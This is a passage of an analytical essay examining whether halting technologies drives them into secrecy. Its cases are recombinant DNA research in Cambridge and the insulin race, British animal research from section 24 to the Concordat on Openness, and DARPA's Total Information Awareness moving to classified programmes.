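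The council also set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to recommend a policy. Its members were residents, including a nun, an engineer and a community activist. They visited laboratories at Harvard and MIT and watched a debate between Baltimore and George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research. Both men had won Nobel Prizes, so the members could not simply defer to the more eminent one. According to the Harvard Crimson, the board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, then deliberated for 25 hours.

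In January 1977 the board decided unanimously that the research could continue under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. In February the council made almost all of the board's recommendations law, including a place for a community representative on the committees that oversaw the work. Even Vellucci voted in favour. The ordinance applied the guidelines to everyone in the city, including any company that opened a laboratory there.

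This halt did come from public alarm, and it made the research more visible. The Harvard biologist Walter Gilbert remembered setting up counters in the street to talk to residents and bringing council representatives to see the laboratories. The scientists had a strong reason to do so, because they needed the city's permission to start again.

Some research moved elsewhere. The biologist Thomas Maniatis left Harvard to continue his work at Cold Spring Harbor, which had a laboratory with better containment, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"*. The biotechnology company Biogen, founded in 1978, put its first major laboratory in Geneva at a time when investors feared a patchwork of American rules. Neither case is evidence that research was concealed.

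### The laws that Congress did not pass

By 1978, members of Congress had introduced sixteen bills to regulate the research. Richard Ottinger, a congressman from New York, proposed fines of up to $50,000 and prison for breaking the NIH guidelines. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a national commission of eleven members, most of them non-scientists, to license laboratories. His bill would have covered companies as well as universities.

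Scientists lobbied hard against the bills. William McGill, the president of Columbia University, said the atmosphere reminded him of Galileo and the Inquisition. Berg, who had done more than anyone to publicise the risks, now travelled the country arguing against legislation. Kennedy put off action on his bill in September 1977, and Xconomy says the legislation died in a House committee, partly because two chairmen disliked each other.

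Congress passed none of the proposed laws, but Cambridge passed its ordinance and, as Berger notes, Maryland adopted the NIH guidelines as state law. The National Library of Medicine is therefore wrong to say that none of the proposed federal, state or local laws passed. New York's legislature passed a licensing bill, but the governor vetoed it after scientists and universities objected.

### Testing the risk

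The scientists argued in 1977 that new evidence made the dangers look smaller. Roy Curtiss, an expert on *E. coli*, said the weakened strain was very unlikely to survive outside the laboratory or pass its DNA to hardier bacteria. Cohen argued that bacteria and higher organisms exchange genes in nature anyway. In February 1978 Berg wrote in a new draft letter that more than 250 studies had produced no sign of harm.

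That was only partly reassuring. If 250 independent trials produce no accidents, the true accident rate could still be as high as about 1.2% (3 ÷ 250) at the 95% confidence level. Cancer can also take decades to appear. Someone needed to test the danger directly by trying to cause the harm that people feared.

Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH led the best-known attempt. They used polyoma, a virus that infects mice easily and can cause tumours in rodents. They joined its DNA to plasmids and to viruses that infect bacteria, then put the recombinant DNA into weakened *E. coli*. The work took place in a P4 laboratory at Fort Detrick, the former centre of the American biological weapons programme. The team gave mice the bacteria by mouth or by injection, then tested their blood for antibodies that would show a polyoma infection.

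The live bacteria did not infect the mice. Injections of purified recombinant material containing two joined copies of the virus's DNA infected some mice, but far less readily than the virus itself. This suggested that a tumour virus becomes less dangerous once its DNA is inside a bacterium, because the DNA has to get out and reach the animal's cells intact.

For comparison, Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979) tested the viral DNA on its own in *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*. Injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient at infecting mice than whole virus particles. A typical infective injection contained between 0.0001 and 0.001 micrograms of DNA, yet mice that ate whole micrograms, at least a thousand times as much, did not become infected. Swallowing is also how a laboratory worker would most likely take in escaped bacteria.

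The historian Susan Wright has criticised how scientists planned the risk tests. Grist, an environmental magazine, quotes a transcript in which participants at a planning meeting admitted that using known pathogens made more scientific sense but would be a political mistake. One called it "molecular politics, not molecular biology". Avoiding known pathogens limited what the experiments could show, because a test with a weakened strain and a mouse virus gives little evidence of whether a new gene could make an already dangerous germ worse.

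The criticism is weaker on the question of publication. Rowe, Martin and their colleagues published a paper on tumour tests in hamsters in *Science* in September 1979, although Grist says that some test animals developed tumours and that the disturbing results never appeared in a major journal. Officials may well have played down the awkward results at press conferences, but other scientists could read about the experiments.

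The NIH relaxed its guidelines in December 1978 and again in January 1980, when it put nearly all experiments at the lowest level of concern. The advisory committee considered making the rules non-mandatory, but the much looser version that the NIH adopted in 1982 still bound institutions with NIH grants. Distillations instead says that the rules became non-mandatory in 1981.

### The insulin race

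The clearest case of concealment came from a race to clone the insulin gene. Early in 1977 Axel Ullrich, a researcher at UCSF, put the rat insulin gene into bacteria using a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. His head of department, William Rutter, discussed this with a deputy director of the NIH, and Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March. He then repeated the experiment with another plasmid, which the NIH certified in April.

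Rutter and his colleague Howard Goodman announced the result at a press conference on 23 May but did not mention the breach. The breach became public around the end of September in several reports, including Science News' *Insulin Gene Researchers Admit Breach of Rules* (1977). The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that the work had created no hazard and that the researchers said they had destroyed it as soon as they realised their mistake.

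The public learned of the breach about six months after it ended. The breach was small, since the gene came from a rat and the first plasmid was, if anything, safer than the approved replacement. The silence mattered more, because Congress spent that summer deciding whether scientists could regulate themselves, and Kennedy backed down before the news came out. The case partly fits the claim that restrictions cause secrecy, because without the rule there would have been no breach to hide. But the researchers were racing rival laboratories, and they did the forbidden work in an ordinary university department, where colleagues and eventually a reporter heard about it.

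Berger mentions a second reported violation, at Harvard, which also became public within about a year and a half of the guidelines. Two known cases are weak evidence of how many others went unnoticed, but they suggest that gossip, rivals and journalists partly made up for the NIH's lack of inspectors.

Company research was harder for the public to follow. Many companies voluntarily sent their plans to the NIH committee for approval, but the committee reviewed them in closed sessions because they contained trade secrets. Citizens could read the rules without knowing exactly what a company was doing under them. This secrecy was probably ordinary commercial confidentiality and owed little to the halts. Cohen reportedly wanted to keep his work with Boyer quiet in 1973, before any moratorium. Kennedy's bill would have given regulators more power over industry, so the defeat of this restriction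 left more of the work out of public view.

The rules also influenced the race to make human insulin. Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded, used insulin genes that chemists had built from scratch, which raised fewer containment problems than genes taken from human cells. According to the National Academies' *Sources of Medical Technology* (1995), Genentech was the first to make human insulin and licensed it to Eli Lilly. Using synthetic genes was a legal way around the restrictions, and the company advertised its success.

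Gilbert's group at Harvard wanted to use the natural human gene, which American rules allowed only under the highest containment. In 1978 the group went to use a P4 laboratory at Porton Down, the British government's centre for research on chemical and biological weapons. They had permission and went there to comply with the safety rules. According to later accounts, they failed because rat DNA had contaminated their samples.

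### Was Asilomar a success?

The Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research* quotes Berg's view that public discussion led to a consensus for a measured approach and so helped scientists avoid restrictive national laws. Watson, by contrast, thought the scientists had frightened the public with dangers they had imagined, and in 1977 he called the whole affair "hopelessly overblown".

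Both men judged with hindsight that nobody had in 1974. The feared epidemics did not happen, but scientists learned this partly by starting with cautious experiments and relaxing the rules as results came in. Berg also leaves out luck, including the quarrel in the House committee.

Other critics object to what the meeting left out. At Asilomar, the lawyer Alexander Capron told the scientists that they were not competent to weigh the risks and benefits, because that was a decision for society. Three years later, Berger similarly argued that scientists can estimate a danger but have no special authority to decide how much of it other people should bear. He added that biologists who work with germs every day may accept risks that most people would refuse.

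The published statement supports much of this criticism. It covers containment in great detail but does not discuss weapons or the genetic engineering of people, the possibility that had troubled Mertz from the start. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who was Gilbert's student during the controversy, told The Harvard Crimson that the debate had almost entirely concerned accidents and had ignored deliberate misuse. That was a serious omission. The Soviet programme was already preparing to use modern genetics for weapons, although a voluntary pause among university biologists would have done nothing to stop it.

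These arguments resumed around the fiftieth anniversary of the Asilomar conference in 2025. Baltimore told Distillations that "things would have been a lot worse" if the scientists had not acted. Luis Campos, a historian who organised an anniversary meeting at Asilomar, was more interested in how uncertain the original participants had been. He wanted people facing newer technologies, including AI, to look back at a time when well-trained scientists disagreed and changed their minds.

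Cambridge is the best evidence on whether the Asilomar organisers needed to keep the discussion so narrow. Many scientists feared that ordinary people would not understand the research and would ban it. The review board's members had no background in the field and heard the opponents at length, yet after about six months they reached a position close to the NIH's. By then, Cambridge residents knew far more about the laboratories' work than the scientists at Asilomar had told them.

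## Animal research in Britain, 1986–2026: from hiding to openness

Unlike the biologists working with recombinant DNA, who published their safety rules and argued about them in public, British scientists who experimented on animals mostly kept quiet. Their work was legal and licensed, but many universities and companies avoided mentioning it, even to their own employees. Hobson and Cruddace (2025), in *Concordat on Openness on Animal Research in the UK Annual Report 2025*, say that before 2014 staff in administration or other departments often didn't know that their organisation used animals.

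Parliament never banned animal research. Many people objected to it on moral grounds, a few of them attacked researchers, and laboratories hid work they were allowed to do. The laboratories became much more open after the police had dealt with the worst of the violence.

### Section 24

In Britain, an experiment that may cause an animal pain or lasting harm needs a licence from the Home Office, the interior ministry. The application has to explain the experiment and what will happen to the animals. The Court of Appeal's judgment in *British Union for the Abolition of Vivisection v Home Office & Anor* describes a 1998 licence of almost 40 pages, about 30 of them closely typed scientific description. The Home Office therefore knows much about animal experiments that the public does not.

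Section 24 of the *Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986* makes it a crime for people to disclose information they learned while carrying out functions under the Act if they know or have good reason to believe that it was "given in confidence". The maximum prison sentence is two years, but disclosing information as part of their job is not an offence. This is a form of classification, although it depends on how the applicant supplied the information, not on an official marking it secret.

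Even supporters of animal research disagreed about whom Section 24 of the Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act (ASPA) covers. *The Secrecy Law That Is Heading For the Scrapheap* (Magee, 2014), written for the advocacy group Understanding Animal Research, says it binds universities as well as the government. The Academy of Medical Sciences' *The Home Office's review of Section 24 of ASPA* says it applies only to the Home Office. The wording fits the Academy's view better. A university that describes its own experiments is not usually revealing something it learned as a regulator, so universities that said nothing were mostly silent by choice.

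According to the campaign group Naturewatch Foundation's *Transparency and Animal Experiments* (2023), the section was meant to protect applicants' confidential information and intellectual property. This is ordinary commercial confidentiality, so protest doesn't seem to have been the reason for the section.

### The campaign against Huntingdon Life Sciences

Most opponents of animal research wrote letters, marched or lobbied Parliament. A small minority broke into laboratories, and a few used violence. In 1990 bombs exploded under two researchers' cars, and one bomb injured a baby in a passing pushchair.

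Huntingdon Life Sciences, a company in Cambridgeshire, tested drugs and chemicals on animals for other firms. In 1997 Channel 4 broadcast undercover footage of its employees hitting beagles, and a court later convicted two of them of cruelty. People had good reason to be angry, and neither the company nor the government's inspectors had told them about the cruelty.

Activists founded Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty in 1999 to put Huntingdon Life Sciences out of business. They targeted the banks, insurers, couriers and cleaners that the laboratory depended on, because these firms had little reason to put up with trouble over another company's experiments. Some supporters only demonstrated outside the firms, but others damaged cars, sent hoax bombs and falsely accused people of paedophilia to their neighbours. In February 2001 attackers beat Huntingdon's managing director, Brian Cass, with pickaxe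 handles outside his home.

The campaign nearly worked. The company lost its commercial bank, and in 2001 the Bank of England gave it an account, which was very unusual. Its owners moved the parent company to the United States, where shareholders could hide their names more easily. The animal tests continued in Britain, under licence as before. The campaign did cause secrecy, but mostly about who invested in the company and who supplied it.

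### The cancelled Cambridge laboratory

Cambridge University wanted to build a centre at the edge of the city for brain research on monkeys. The local council refused permission, partly because of police concerns about protests at the site. After a public inquiry, the planning inspector also recommended refusal, but the government overruled him in November 2003.

Two months later the university gave up the plan. It blamed the cost, which had risen from about £24 million to £32 million, partly because of security. The protesters celebrated a victory, and they had certainly contributed. Lawful objections had caused much of the delay, and the threat of violence had made expensive security necessary. It's hard to say which did more to end the project.

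The cancellation was the closest the dispute came to halting research, but it stopped only one building. Cambridge scientists went on using monkeys in the university's existing laboratories, which remained as hidden from the public as before.

Oxford University had similar trouble but finished its new animal laboratory. The contractor pulled out in 2004 after intimidation. When work restarted the following year, the building's purpose was publicly known, but the university kept the new builders' identity secret, and some of them covered their faces on site.

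### Safety or scrutiny?

An organisation can hide a builder's name to protect him from attack, and the public loses very little. Hiding how much an animal is expected to suffer, or why the researcher rejected an alternative, also protects the institution from criticism. Organisations could often remove the names and addresses from a document and publish the rest.

The British Union for the Abolition of Vivisection (BUAV), a group opposed to experiments on living animals, asked the Home Office for more of this information under the Freedom of Information Act. *Freedom of information* (2023), an animal-law organisation's account of the case, says that the Home Office had conceded in 1998 that it could not promise applicants complete confidentiality. It still refused the BUAV's request, citing health and safety, commercial interests and section 24, among other grounds.

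The Information Commissioner, who rules on such refusals, decided that section 24 covered everything the Home Office had withheld, so he never considered the other grounds, and neither did any court. The Court of Appeal ruled for the Home Office in 2008. Fear of violence was a serious reason for secrecy in those years, but the Home Office won without having to show that releasing the missing passages would put anyone in danger.

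### Arrests first, openness later

Parliament gave the police new powers in 2001 to move protesters away from people's homes. The same law let company directors at risk of violence keep their home addresses off the public register, which slightly increased secrecy.

A second law, in 2005, made it a specific crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to disrupt an animal research organisation's business through criminal acts or certain other unlawful conduct, or to threaten people because of their links with one. Campaigners could still ask a supplier to drop a laboratory, or demonstrate outside its offices. A national police unit coordinated investigations. In January 2009 a judge sentenced seven people to between four and eleven years in prison for their part in blackmailing companies linked to Huntingdon.

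By then, fear was a weaker excuse for saying nothing, and research organisations soon had falling public support to worry about. The polling company Ipsos MORI had asked people since 1999 whether they could accept animal experiments for medical research. Its *Public attitudes to animal research in 2018* (2018) reports that about three-quarters agreed until the 2012 survey, when the figure fell to about two-thirds. Later that year a group of research organisations signed a Declaration on Openness, which led to a public consultation and, in May 2014, the Concordat on Openness on Animal Research.

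Its supporters believed that secrecy made the public trust them less. The evidence for this is mixed. In March 2014, 44% of people described animal research organisations as secretive, more than chose any other description. But Times Higher Education reports that the share who thought the rules were well enforced rose from 29% in 1999 to 50% in 2014, with a sharp rise by 2005. Confidence in regulation was growing fastest in some of the years when researchers were most afraid to speak. Perhaps the attacks won them some sympathy, but the surveys can't show that.

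### What the Concordat requires

The Concordat is voluntary. Signatories make four promises:

1. to be clear about when, how and why they use animals in research
2. to improve their communications with the media and the public
3. to give the public opportunities to learn about animal research
4. to report on their progress every year.

Apart from the annual report, the main thing signatories must do is publish a statement on their website explaining why they use animals or support their use. They can choose to do far more.

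The number of signatories to the Concordat on Openness rose from 72 in 2014 to 129 in the 2025 report, and its website listed 132 in June 2026. Of the 129, 83 carry out animal research, and the other 46 are bodies such as charities and learned societies that fund or support it.

The annual reports record how many signatories carried out each activity. In the year to May 2025, according to Hobson and Cruddace, 57 signatories let outside visitors into their animal facilities and six let in journalists. Forty-nine of the research organisations published the actual severity of their procedures, and 20 published minutes from their animal welfare and ethics committees. Nineteen signatories showed pictures or video of animals clearly harmed by an experiment, such as mice with visible tumours.

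Signatories report most of these figures themselves and nobody audits them, although Understanding Animal Research, which runs the Concordat, checks the websites. Counting open days or web pages doesn't show whether visitors learned anything important or whether the animals were any better off.

### Did openness change public opinion?

Ipsos MORI began a revised survey just before the Concordat and repeated it twice, interviewing people face to face each time. The main question was whether they could accept the use of animals in scientific research if it was "for medical research purposes and there is no alternative".

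| | March 2014 | Spring 2016 | Autumn 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people interviewed | 969 | 987 | 1,011 |
| Can accept it for medical research if there is no alternative | 68% | 65% | 65% |
| Say research organisations "are secretive" | 44% | 42% | 41% |
| Say research "sometimes goes on without an official licence" | 50% | 47% | 44% |
| Say the rules "are well-enforced" | 35% | 34% | 29% |
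| Say animals should not be used in any research, on welfare grounds | 31% | 35% | 38% |

Small changes in a survey like this may be due to chance. For a figure near 67%, the margin of error on the difference between 2014 and 2018 is roughly

1.96 × √[0.67 × 0.33 × (1/969 + 1/1,011)] ≈ 0.04

or four percentage points. The three-point falls in acceptance and in perceived secrecy are both smaller than that, so neither is good evidence of a real change.

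Some of the larger changes in opinion look good for the Concordat. Fewer people suspected unlicensed research, and the share who called research organisations well regulated rose from 21% to 26%. But fewer people thought the rules were well enforced, and more wanted no animal research at all. Knowing more about experiments may make some people like them less, but that would make openness a failure only if its purpose was to win support.

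These figures are not directly comparable with those from surveys before 2014. The old and new versions of the survey both ran that year, and 50% of people in the old one thought the rules were well enforced, against 35% in the new one. Ipsos' *Attitudes to animal research in 2014* explains that the versions differ in question order, wording and answer options.

The survey stopped after 2018, so for most of the Concordat's existence there has been no comparable measure of whether it was affecting opinion. In January 2024, the chair of the Animals in Science Committee, which advises the government, wrote to a minister about the loss of the survey. The UK Government's *Replacing animals in science*, a strategy published in November 2025, promised to restart the survey in 2026 and repeat it every two years.

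### Is it just publicity?

Animal-protection groups object that the Concordat lets laboratories choose what to show. A university can release a film of healthy mice and say little about an experiment that went badly, leaving outsiders without enough information to challenge it. Hellier (2026), in *Transparency in Animal Research*, argues for changes to the law instead, including better official statistics, stronger public summaries of licensed projects and reform of section 24.

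The signatories reply that they publish harms as well as benefits, and the severity figures and pictures of sick animals partly support this. Companies add that they often can't discuss a study because the results belong to a client. When signatories reviewed the Concordat in 2025, they decided against new compulsory requirements because they feared these would put organisations off joining or staying.

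That is a reasonable way to keep membership high, but it doesn't answer the critics' main point. Hobson and Cruddace themselves say that many signatories find it difficult to discuss the limitations of animal experiments, and that only a few organisations are leading the way. Organisations also have a lot of room to present their work favourably. In July 2026 the University of Manchester announced in *Ten organisations carried out half of all animal research in Great Britain* that 82% of procedures caused no more pain than an injection, which means that 18% caused more.

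Compulsory reporting has also revealed cases of laboratories breaking the rules. Parallel Parliament's *Animal Experiments* (2026), a copy of a parliamentary question, cites the government regulator's report for 2024, which described 146 such cases involving 22,204 animals. The Concordat gives the public much more information than it had in 2004, but people still depend mainly on inspectors, whistleblowers and hidden cameras for evidence of wrongdoing.

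### Attacks and animal welfare

The decisive arrests and prison sentences came well before the Concordat began in 2014, so it cannot have ended the violence of the Huntingdon years. It's more likely that safer conditions made openness possible. Organisations have since found that they can say a good deal about their animal research without bringing the old dangers back. Hobson and Cruddace mention a recent rise in activism but say it has not deterred most signatories.

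Most of the public distinguished protest from violence. In the 2018 survey, 64% thought it acceptable to demonstrate outside a laboratory and 36% outside a company that supplied one, but only 8% outside a researcher's home, and 1% accepted physical violence. Laboratories that treated all their critics as security threats were avoiding many people who only wanted an answer.

There is even less evidence about animal welfare. The University of Glasgow reports 2,537,507 procedures in Great Britain in 2025, down from around four million a year in the mid-2010s. But funding, scientific methods and regulation also changed, and the total doesn't measure how much each animal suffered. An MP quoted in Westminster Brief's *Animal testing* (2026) pointed out that experiments on dogs rose by 9% in 2025 while the total fell. Signatories say the Concordat has raised the standing of the people who care for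 the animals. This might improve welfare, but nobody seems to have measured whether it has.

### The law in 2026

The government began consulting on section 24 in 2014, when even research organisations wanted change. The Academy of Medical Sciences supported repeal with safeguards. The Wellcome Trust's *Consultation on the review of Section 24 of the Animals (Scientific Procedures)* (2014) also supported more openness, as long as the law still protected people's safety and commercially sensitive information. That June, Magee described the "secrecy law" in a title as heading for the scrapheap.

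Work on the reform stopped after a change of administration in 2015. A minister wrote in 2022 that the government intended to consult people about it again, according to Parallel Parliament's *Animal Experiments* (2025). In a written answer in January 2026, also reproduced by Parallel Parliament, the minister Dan Jarvis said the Home Office was still reviewing the matter internally and still intended to "clarify the position", but he gave no date.

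In June 2026 a parliamentary committee approved amendments to the rules on animal research. Parallel Parliament's *Draft Animal (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 (Amendment) Regulations 2026 Debate* (2026) records the policing minister, Sarah Jones, calling the amendments technical changes that followed Britain's departure from the European Union. She said they would "assure transparency of operation" but did not mention section 24.

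## Total Information Awareness, 2002–2006: a cancelled programme that continued

Total Information Awareness (TIA) was an American research programme that aimed to predict terrorist attacks by searching the everyday records of millions of people. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative research for the Pentagon, started it after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Critics on the left and right feared it would spy on the whole country. In September 2003 Congress passed a law that abolished the programme but funded related work under the classified intelligence budget.

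TIA was public until Congress halted it and partly secret afterwards, so it fits the claim about secrecy much better than the case of the British laboratories, which hid animal experiments that nobody had banned. But Congress authorised the secret work as well as the halt.

### What the programme was for

The idea came from John Poindexter, a retired admiral who had been President Reagan's national security adviser, and his friend Brian Sharkey, who had worked with him on intelligence software. In January 2002 DARPA set up an Information Awareness Office to develop it, with Poindexter in charge.

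Poindexter reasoned that terrorists leave records while they prepare an attack. The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) uses the hijackers of 2001 as its main example. They took flying lessons but showed little interest in taking off or landing, bought one-way tickets late and with cash, and received money from abroad. Telephone records also connected them. None of this was illegal, but someone who had seen it all together might have become suspicious.

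TIA's software would have connected government records, such as visa applications and arrests, with commercial ones, such as car rentals and card payments. Analysts would imagine an attack, work out which transactions the attackers would have to make, and search the records for that pattern. If they found a match, the authorities would investigate the person in the usual way.

According to the Congressional Research Service's March 2003 briefing for Congress, *Total Information Awareness Programs*, Poindexter's office managed 16 research projects. DARPA requested $137.5 million for them in the 2003 fiscal year, but only $10 million was for combining the tools into one prototype. Officials could therefore call TIA a $10 million project while press reports put it at over $200 million across three years.

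The largest share, $53 million, was for data mining (searching large collections of data for patterns) and related methods of identifying people. Other projects translated foreign languages, protected military computer networks or helped officials plan for attacks. TIA never became a working surveillance system, but DARPA tested some of its tools on invented data. At an Army centre in Virginia, it also used intelligence files that analysts could already legally hold, including some about Americans.

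### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose that a country of 300 million people contains 3,000 plotters, or one person in 100,000. Software searches everyone's records. It flags 99% of the plotters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

- plotters flagged: 3,000 × 0.99 = 2,970
- innocent people flagged: 299,997,000 × 0.01 ≈ 3,000,000

Although the software is very accurate, only about one flagged person in 1,000 is a plotter. Innocent people outnumber plotters so heavily that even a small error rate produces a huge number of false alarms. Computer experts gave Congress the same figure of 3 million false alarms a year.

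Real software would probably have been much less accurate. The Congressional Research Service considered a hypothetical case in which DARPA had already narrowed the search to a million records, 5,000 of them belonging to terrorists. If the software caught 30% of the terrorists and wrongly flagged 30% of the others, investigators would have to check 300,000 cases to find 1,500 terrorists.

DARPA replied that it would flag people only after several different checks. That would work well if the checks were independent. In the first example, a second check of equal accuracy would reduce the number of innocent people flagged to about 30,000, and a third would reduce it to 300. The three together would still catch about 2,900 plotters. But different checks can make the same mistake. A foreign student pilot who pays cash for a one-way flight home may look suspicious in the records of his flying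 school, his bank and the airline.

Banks use similar methods to detect card fraud, but they see many frauds and quickly learn which alarms were false. Terrorist attacks were too rare for anyone to refine the software in this way.

### The outcry

TIA was unclassified, and Poindexter described it at a DARPA conference in August 2002. The outcry began on 14 November, when William Safire, a conservative columnist at the *New York Times*, warned that within weeks the government could have a file on every American's purchases, prescriptions and emails. DARPA expected even a prototype to take three to five years. City Journal's *What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us*, which criticises the reaction, describes a frenzy of editorials within hours.

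The programme's logo, an eye on top of a pyramid casting a beam over the globe, made matters worse. Poindexter was also a poor choice to reassure Congress, because a jury had convicted him in 1990 of lying to it about the Iran-Contra affair, in which Reagan's officials secretly sold arms to Iran and used the proceeds to fund rebels in Nicaragua. An appeals court later overturned the conviction.

Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator from Oregon, led the opposition in Congress. His amendment, which became law in February 2003, would cut off DARPA's funding for TIA unless the government sent Congress a detailed report on the programme within 90 days. It also required the Pentagon to get specific permission from Congress before using any part of TIA or transferring it to another agency, except for military operations overseas or foreign intelligence on people who were not American citizens or permanent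 residents.

DARPA delivered its *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) on 20 May. The new name replaced "Total" with "Terrorism" and kept the initials. Northouse (2006) writes that the report also promised to make privacy a "central element" of the programme, but that this did not satisfy the critics. That summer, the critics learned that Poindexter's office was also funding a website where people could bet on future terrorist attacks, and Poindexter resigned in August.

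Congress passed the final ban in September as part of the annual defence budget. *Congress Dismantles Total Information Awareness Spy Program*, a press release from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), gives the votes as 407 to 15 in the House and 95 to 0 in the Senate. These figures exaggerate the agreement about TIA, since members were voting on $368 billion of defence spending. But the opposition was broad, and the ACLU's allies included two conservative groups, the American Conservative Union and the Eagle Forum.

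Public alarm therefore came before the halt and was its main cause, although Poindexter's past and the betting website also contributed. Wyden announced that "the lights are out", according to Government Executive's *Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness*.

### Section 8131

The ban, in section 8131 of the defence appropriations act for 2004, has three parts. The Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003) contains the full text.

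Subsection (a) bars the government from spending money on TIA but exempts "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools for counterterrorism foreign intelligence". A classified annex describes these tools, and the money for them came from the National Foreign Intelligence Program, the shared budget of the intelligence agencies.

Subsection (b) allowed agencies to deploy the exempted tools only for lawful military operations abroad, or for lawful foreign intelligence "conducted wholly overseas, or wholly against non-United States citizens". The second phrase left a gap, because many permanent residents of the United States are not citizens. The subsection restricted only deployment, so research could continue without these limits.

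Subsection (c) defines TIA to include any successor programme in any federal agency, and every component that DARPA had developed. Taken alone, this would have made it illegal to continue the work under a new name and sponsor. The exemption in subsection (a) allowed this, but only for tools described in the annex. The public could not read the annex, so they could not tell which projects the ban covered. Most of this research had been open until Congress cut off its funding, unlike nuclear weapons data, which American law treats as secret from the start.

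Congress made the exemption itself public. House and Senate negotiators mentioned it again in their published explanation of the bill, and the ACLU's press release on the day of the Senate vote also noted the "separate, classified program". IEEE Spectrum's *TIA Is Dead--Long Live TIA* quoted the privacy lawyer David Sobel, who said that the ban does not end the government's data-mining efforts but "drives them underground". A Pentagon advisory panel, the Technology and Privacy Advisory Committee, read the law in much the same way.

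In February 2004, five months after the ban, the Associated Press article *Pentagon's terrorism research lives on at other agencies* (Sniffen, 2004) reported that some of Poindexter's projects had moved to intelligence offices. Congressional officials would not say which ones. Steven Aftergood, who studied government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, said the whole thing looked like "a shell game".

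### Basketball and Topsail

Two years later the journalist Shane Harris published some of the missing names in National Journal (2006). From documents and unnamed intelligence sources, he established that two important parts of TIA had moved to the Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA), a small office that paid companies and universities to develop technology for the intelligence agencies. ARDA was based at the headquarters of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications.

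One of the two parts was the prototype that joined TIA's tools together. In late 2002, the consulting firm Hicks & Associates won a $19 million contract to build it. Sharkey, by then an executive at the firm, told subcontractors in an email that the loss of funding had caused great uncertainty, but that "a new sponsor has come forward". The project's new name would be "Basketball". Another employee reminded staff that TIA "has been terminated and should be referenced in that fashion".

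A Pentagon document showed that Basketball had funding until at least September 2004, and described it in exactly the same words as the original TIA contract. The other part, Genoa II, was software to help analysts and policy makers anticipate attacks, and it became "Topsail". A contractor received $3.7 million for Topsail in October 2005, but by early 2006 the Air Force laboratory managing the contracts had said it was cancelling the project for lack of money.

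| Project | Purpose | Requested for 2003 | After September 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIA prototype | Join the tools into one system | $10.0 million | Moved to ARDA as Basketball |
| Genoa and Genoa II | Help analysts and officials anticipate attacks | $7.0 million | Genoa II moved to ARDA as Topsail |
| Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery | Find connections between people, places and organisations | $14.0 million | Some projects moved to intelligence agencies |
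| Bio-surveillance | Detect a biological attack from health and other data | $13.5 million | Stayed at DARPA |
| Wargaming the Asymmetric Environment | Predict how terrorists would behave | $18.5 million | Stayed at DARPA |

According to IEEE Spectrum, the projects that remained at DARPA, where they stayed in public view, accounted for $51.2 million of the roughly $169 million requested for 2004, or about 30%. Some of the other projects ended, including LifeLog, a plan to record everything a person said and did. The computer scientist Doug Lenat told Sniffen that the closure had left his company with an "enormous seven-figure deficit". Nobody outside the government could calculate how much of the other work had moved into the classified budget.

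### Why the work became secret

Sharkey's email is internal evidence that most of the other cases lack. His firm was building the prototype under an open programme, lost its funding because of the ban, and continued for a secretive sponsor under a new name. For Basketball at least, the halt caused the work to disappear from public view.

Some of TIA might have become secret even without the halt. The Pentagon had always intended to hand over successful tools to intelligence and law enforcement agencies, and the NSA was among those already experimenting with them. ARDA was also paying for similar research. In September 2002, two months before Safire's column, it awarded $64 million in contracts for a project called Novel Intelligence from Massive Data. At least six of the contractors had also worked for Poindexter. Congress left this project alone and few people had heard of it, so such work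 could stay out of public view without a halt.

But without the ban, the TIA projects would probably have stayed public for longer. Congress had considered a milder version in the House bill of July 2003 (*Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004*, Congressional Record, 2003). It would have let DARPA continue the research but required specific permission from Congress before anyone deployed or transferred it, with exceptions for overseas operations and foreign intelligence. The negotiators instead chose the Senate's plan to end the programme's funding.

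The secrecy was legal as long as the annex covered the transferred projects. In a 2013 radio interview on WFDD, Harris said that the people in charge of TIA had made a deal with members of the congressional intelligence committees to move the money into the classified budget. Some legislators therefore knew about the work and had approved it, whereas the leaders of the Soviet biological weapons programme hid a treaty violation from other governments.

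How many knew is unclear. Wyden sat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, but in February 2006 he publicly asked the heads of the intelligence agencies whether Poindexter's projects had moved elsewhere. According to the transcript in Democracy Now!'s *Total Information Awareness Lives On Inside the National Security Agency*, two of them said they didn't know, and General Michael Hayden, who had run the NSA until the previous year, asked to answer "in closed session". Wyden may have suspected the answer and wanted it on the public record. But his spokesman had complained in 2004 that Congress was not getting enough information about this research, so congressional approval did not guarantee effective oversight.

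### The privacy research

Poindexter's office had also been funding research on protecting privacy. Teresa Lunt of the Palo Alto Research Center was developing a "privacy appliance", a device that would sit between an analyst and a database. It would hide names in search results, show each analyst only what he or she was authorised to see, and keep a permanent record of every search. Analysts would learn a person's identity only if they found evidence of terrorism.

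This research lost its funding along with the rest. Lunt offered her software to ARDA, whose data mining was very similar. She told Sniffen (2004, *Data mining continues amid privacy concerns*) that ARDA was not interested because it didn't want to work on anything Congress had refused to fund. Latanya Sweeney, who had developed privacy software for the bio-surveillance project, also failed to find a new sponsor, although that project had stayed at DARPA.

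Congress abolished TIA to protect people's privacy, but the tools for searching their records survived and the best-known tools for protecting their privacy were lost. This is the case's strongest evidence that halting a technology can make it more dangerous. The legal scholar K. A. Taipale called the ban "a pyrrhic victory". The National Research Council concluded that Congress had pushed the work out of public view, freed it from earlier legal restrictions and stopped the privacy research.

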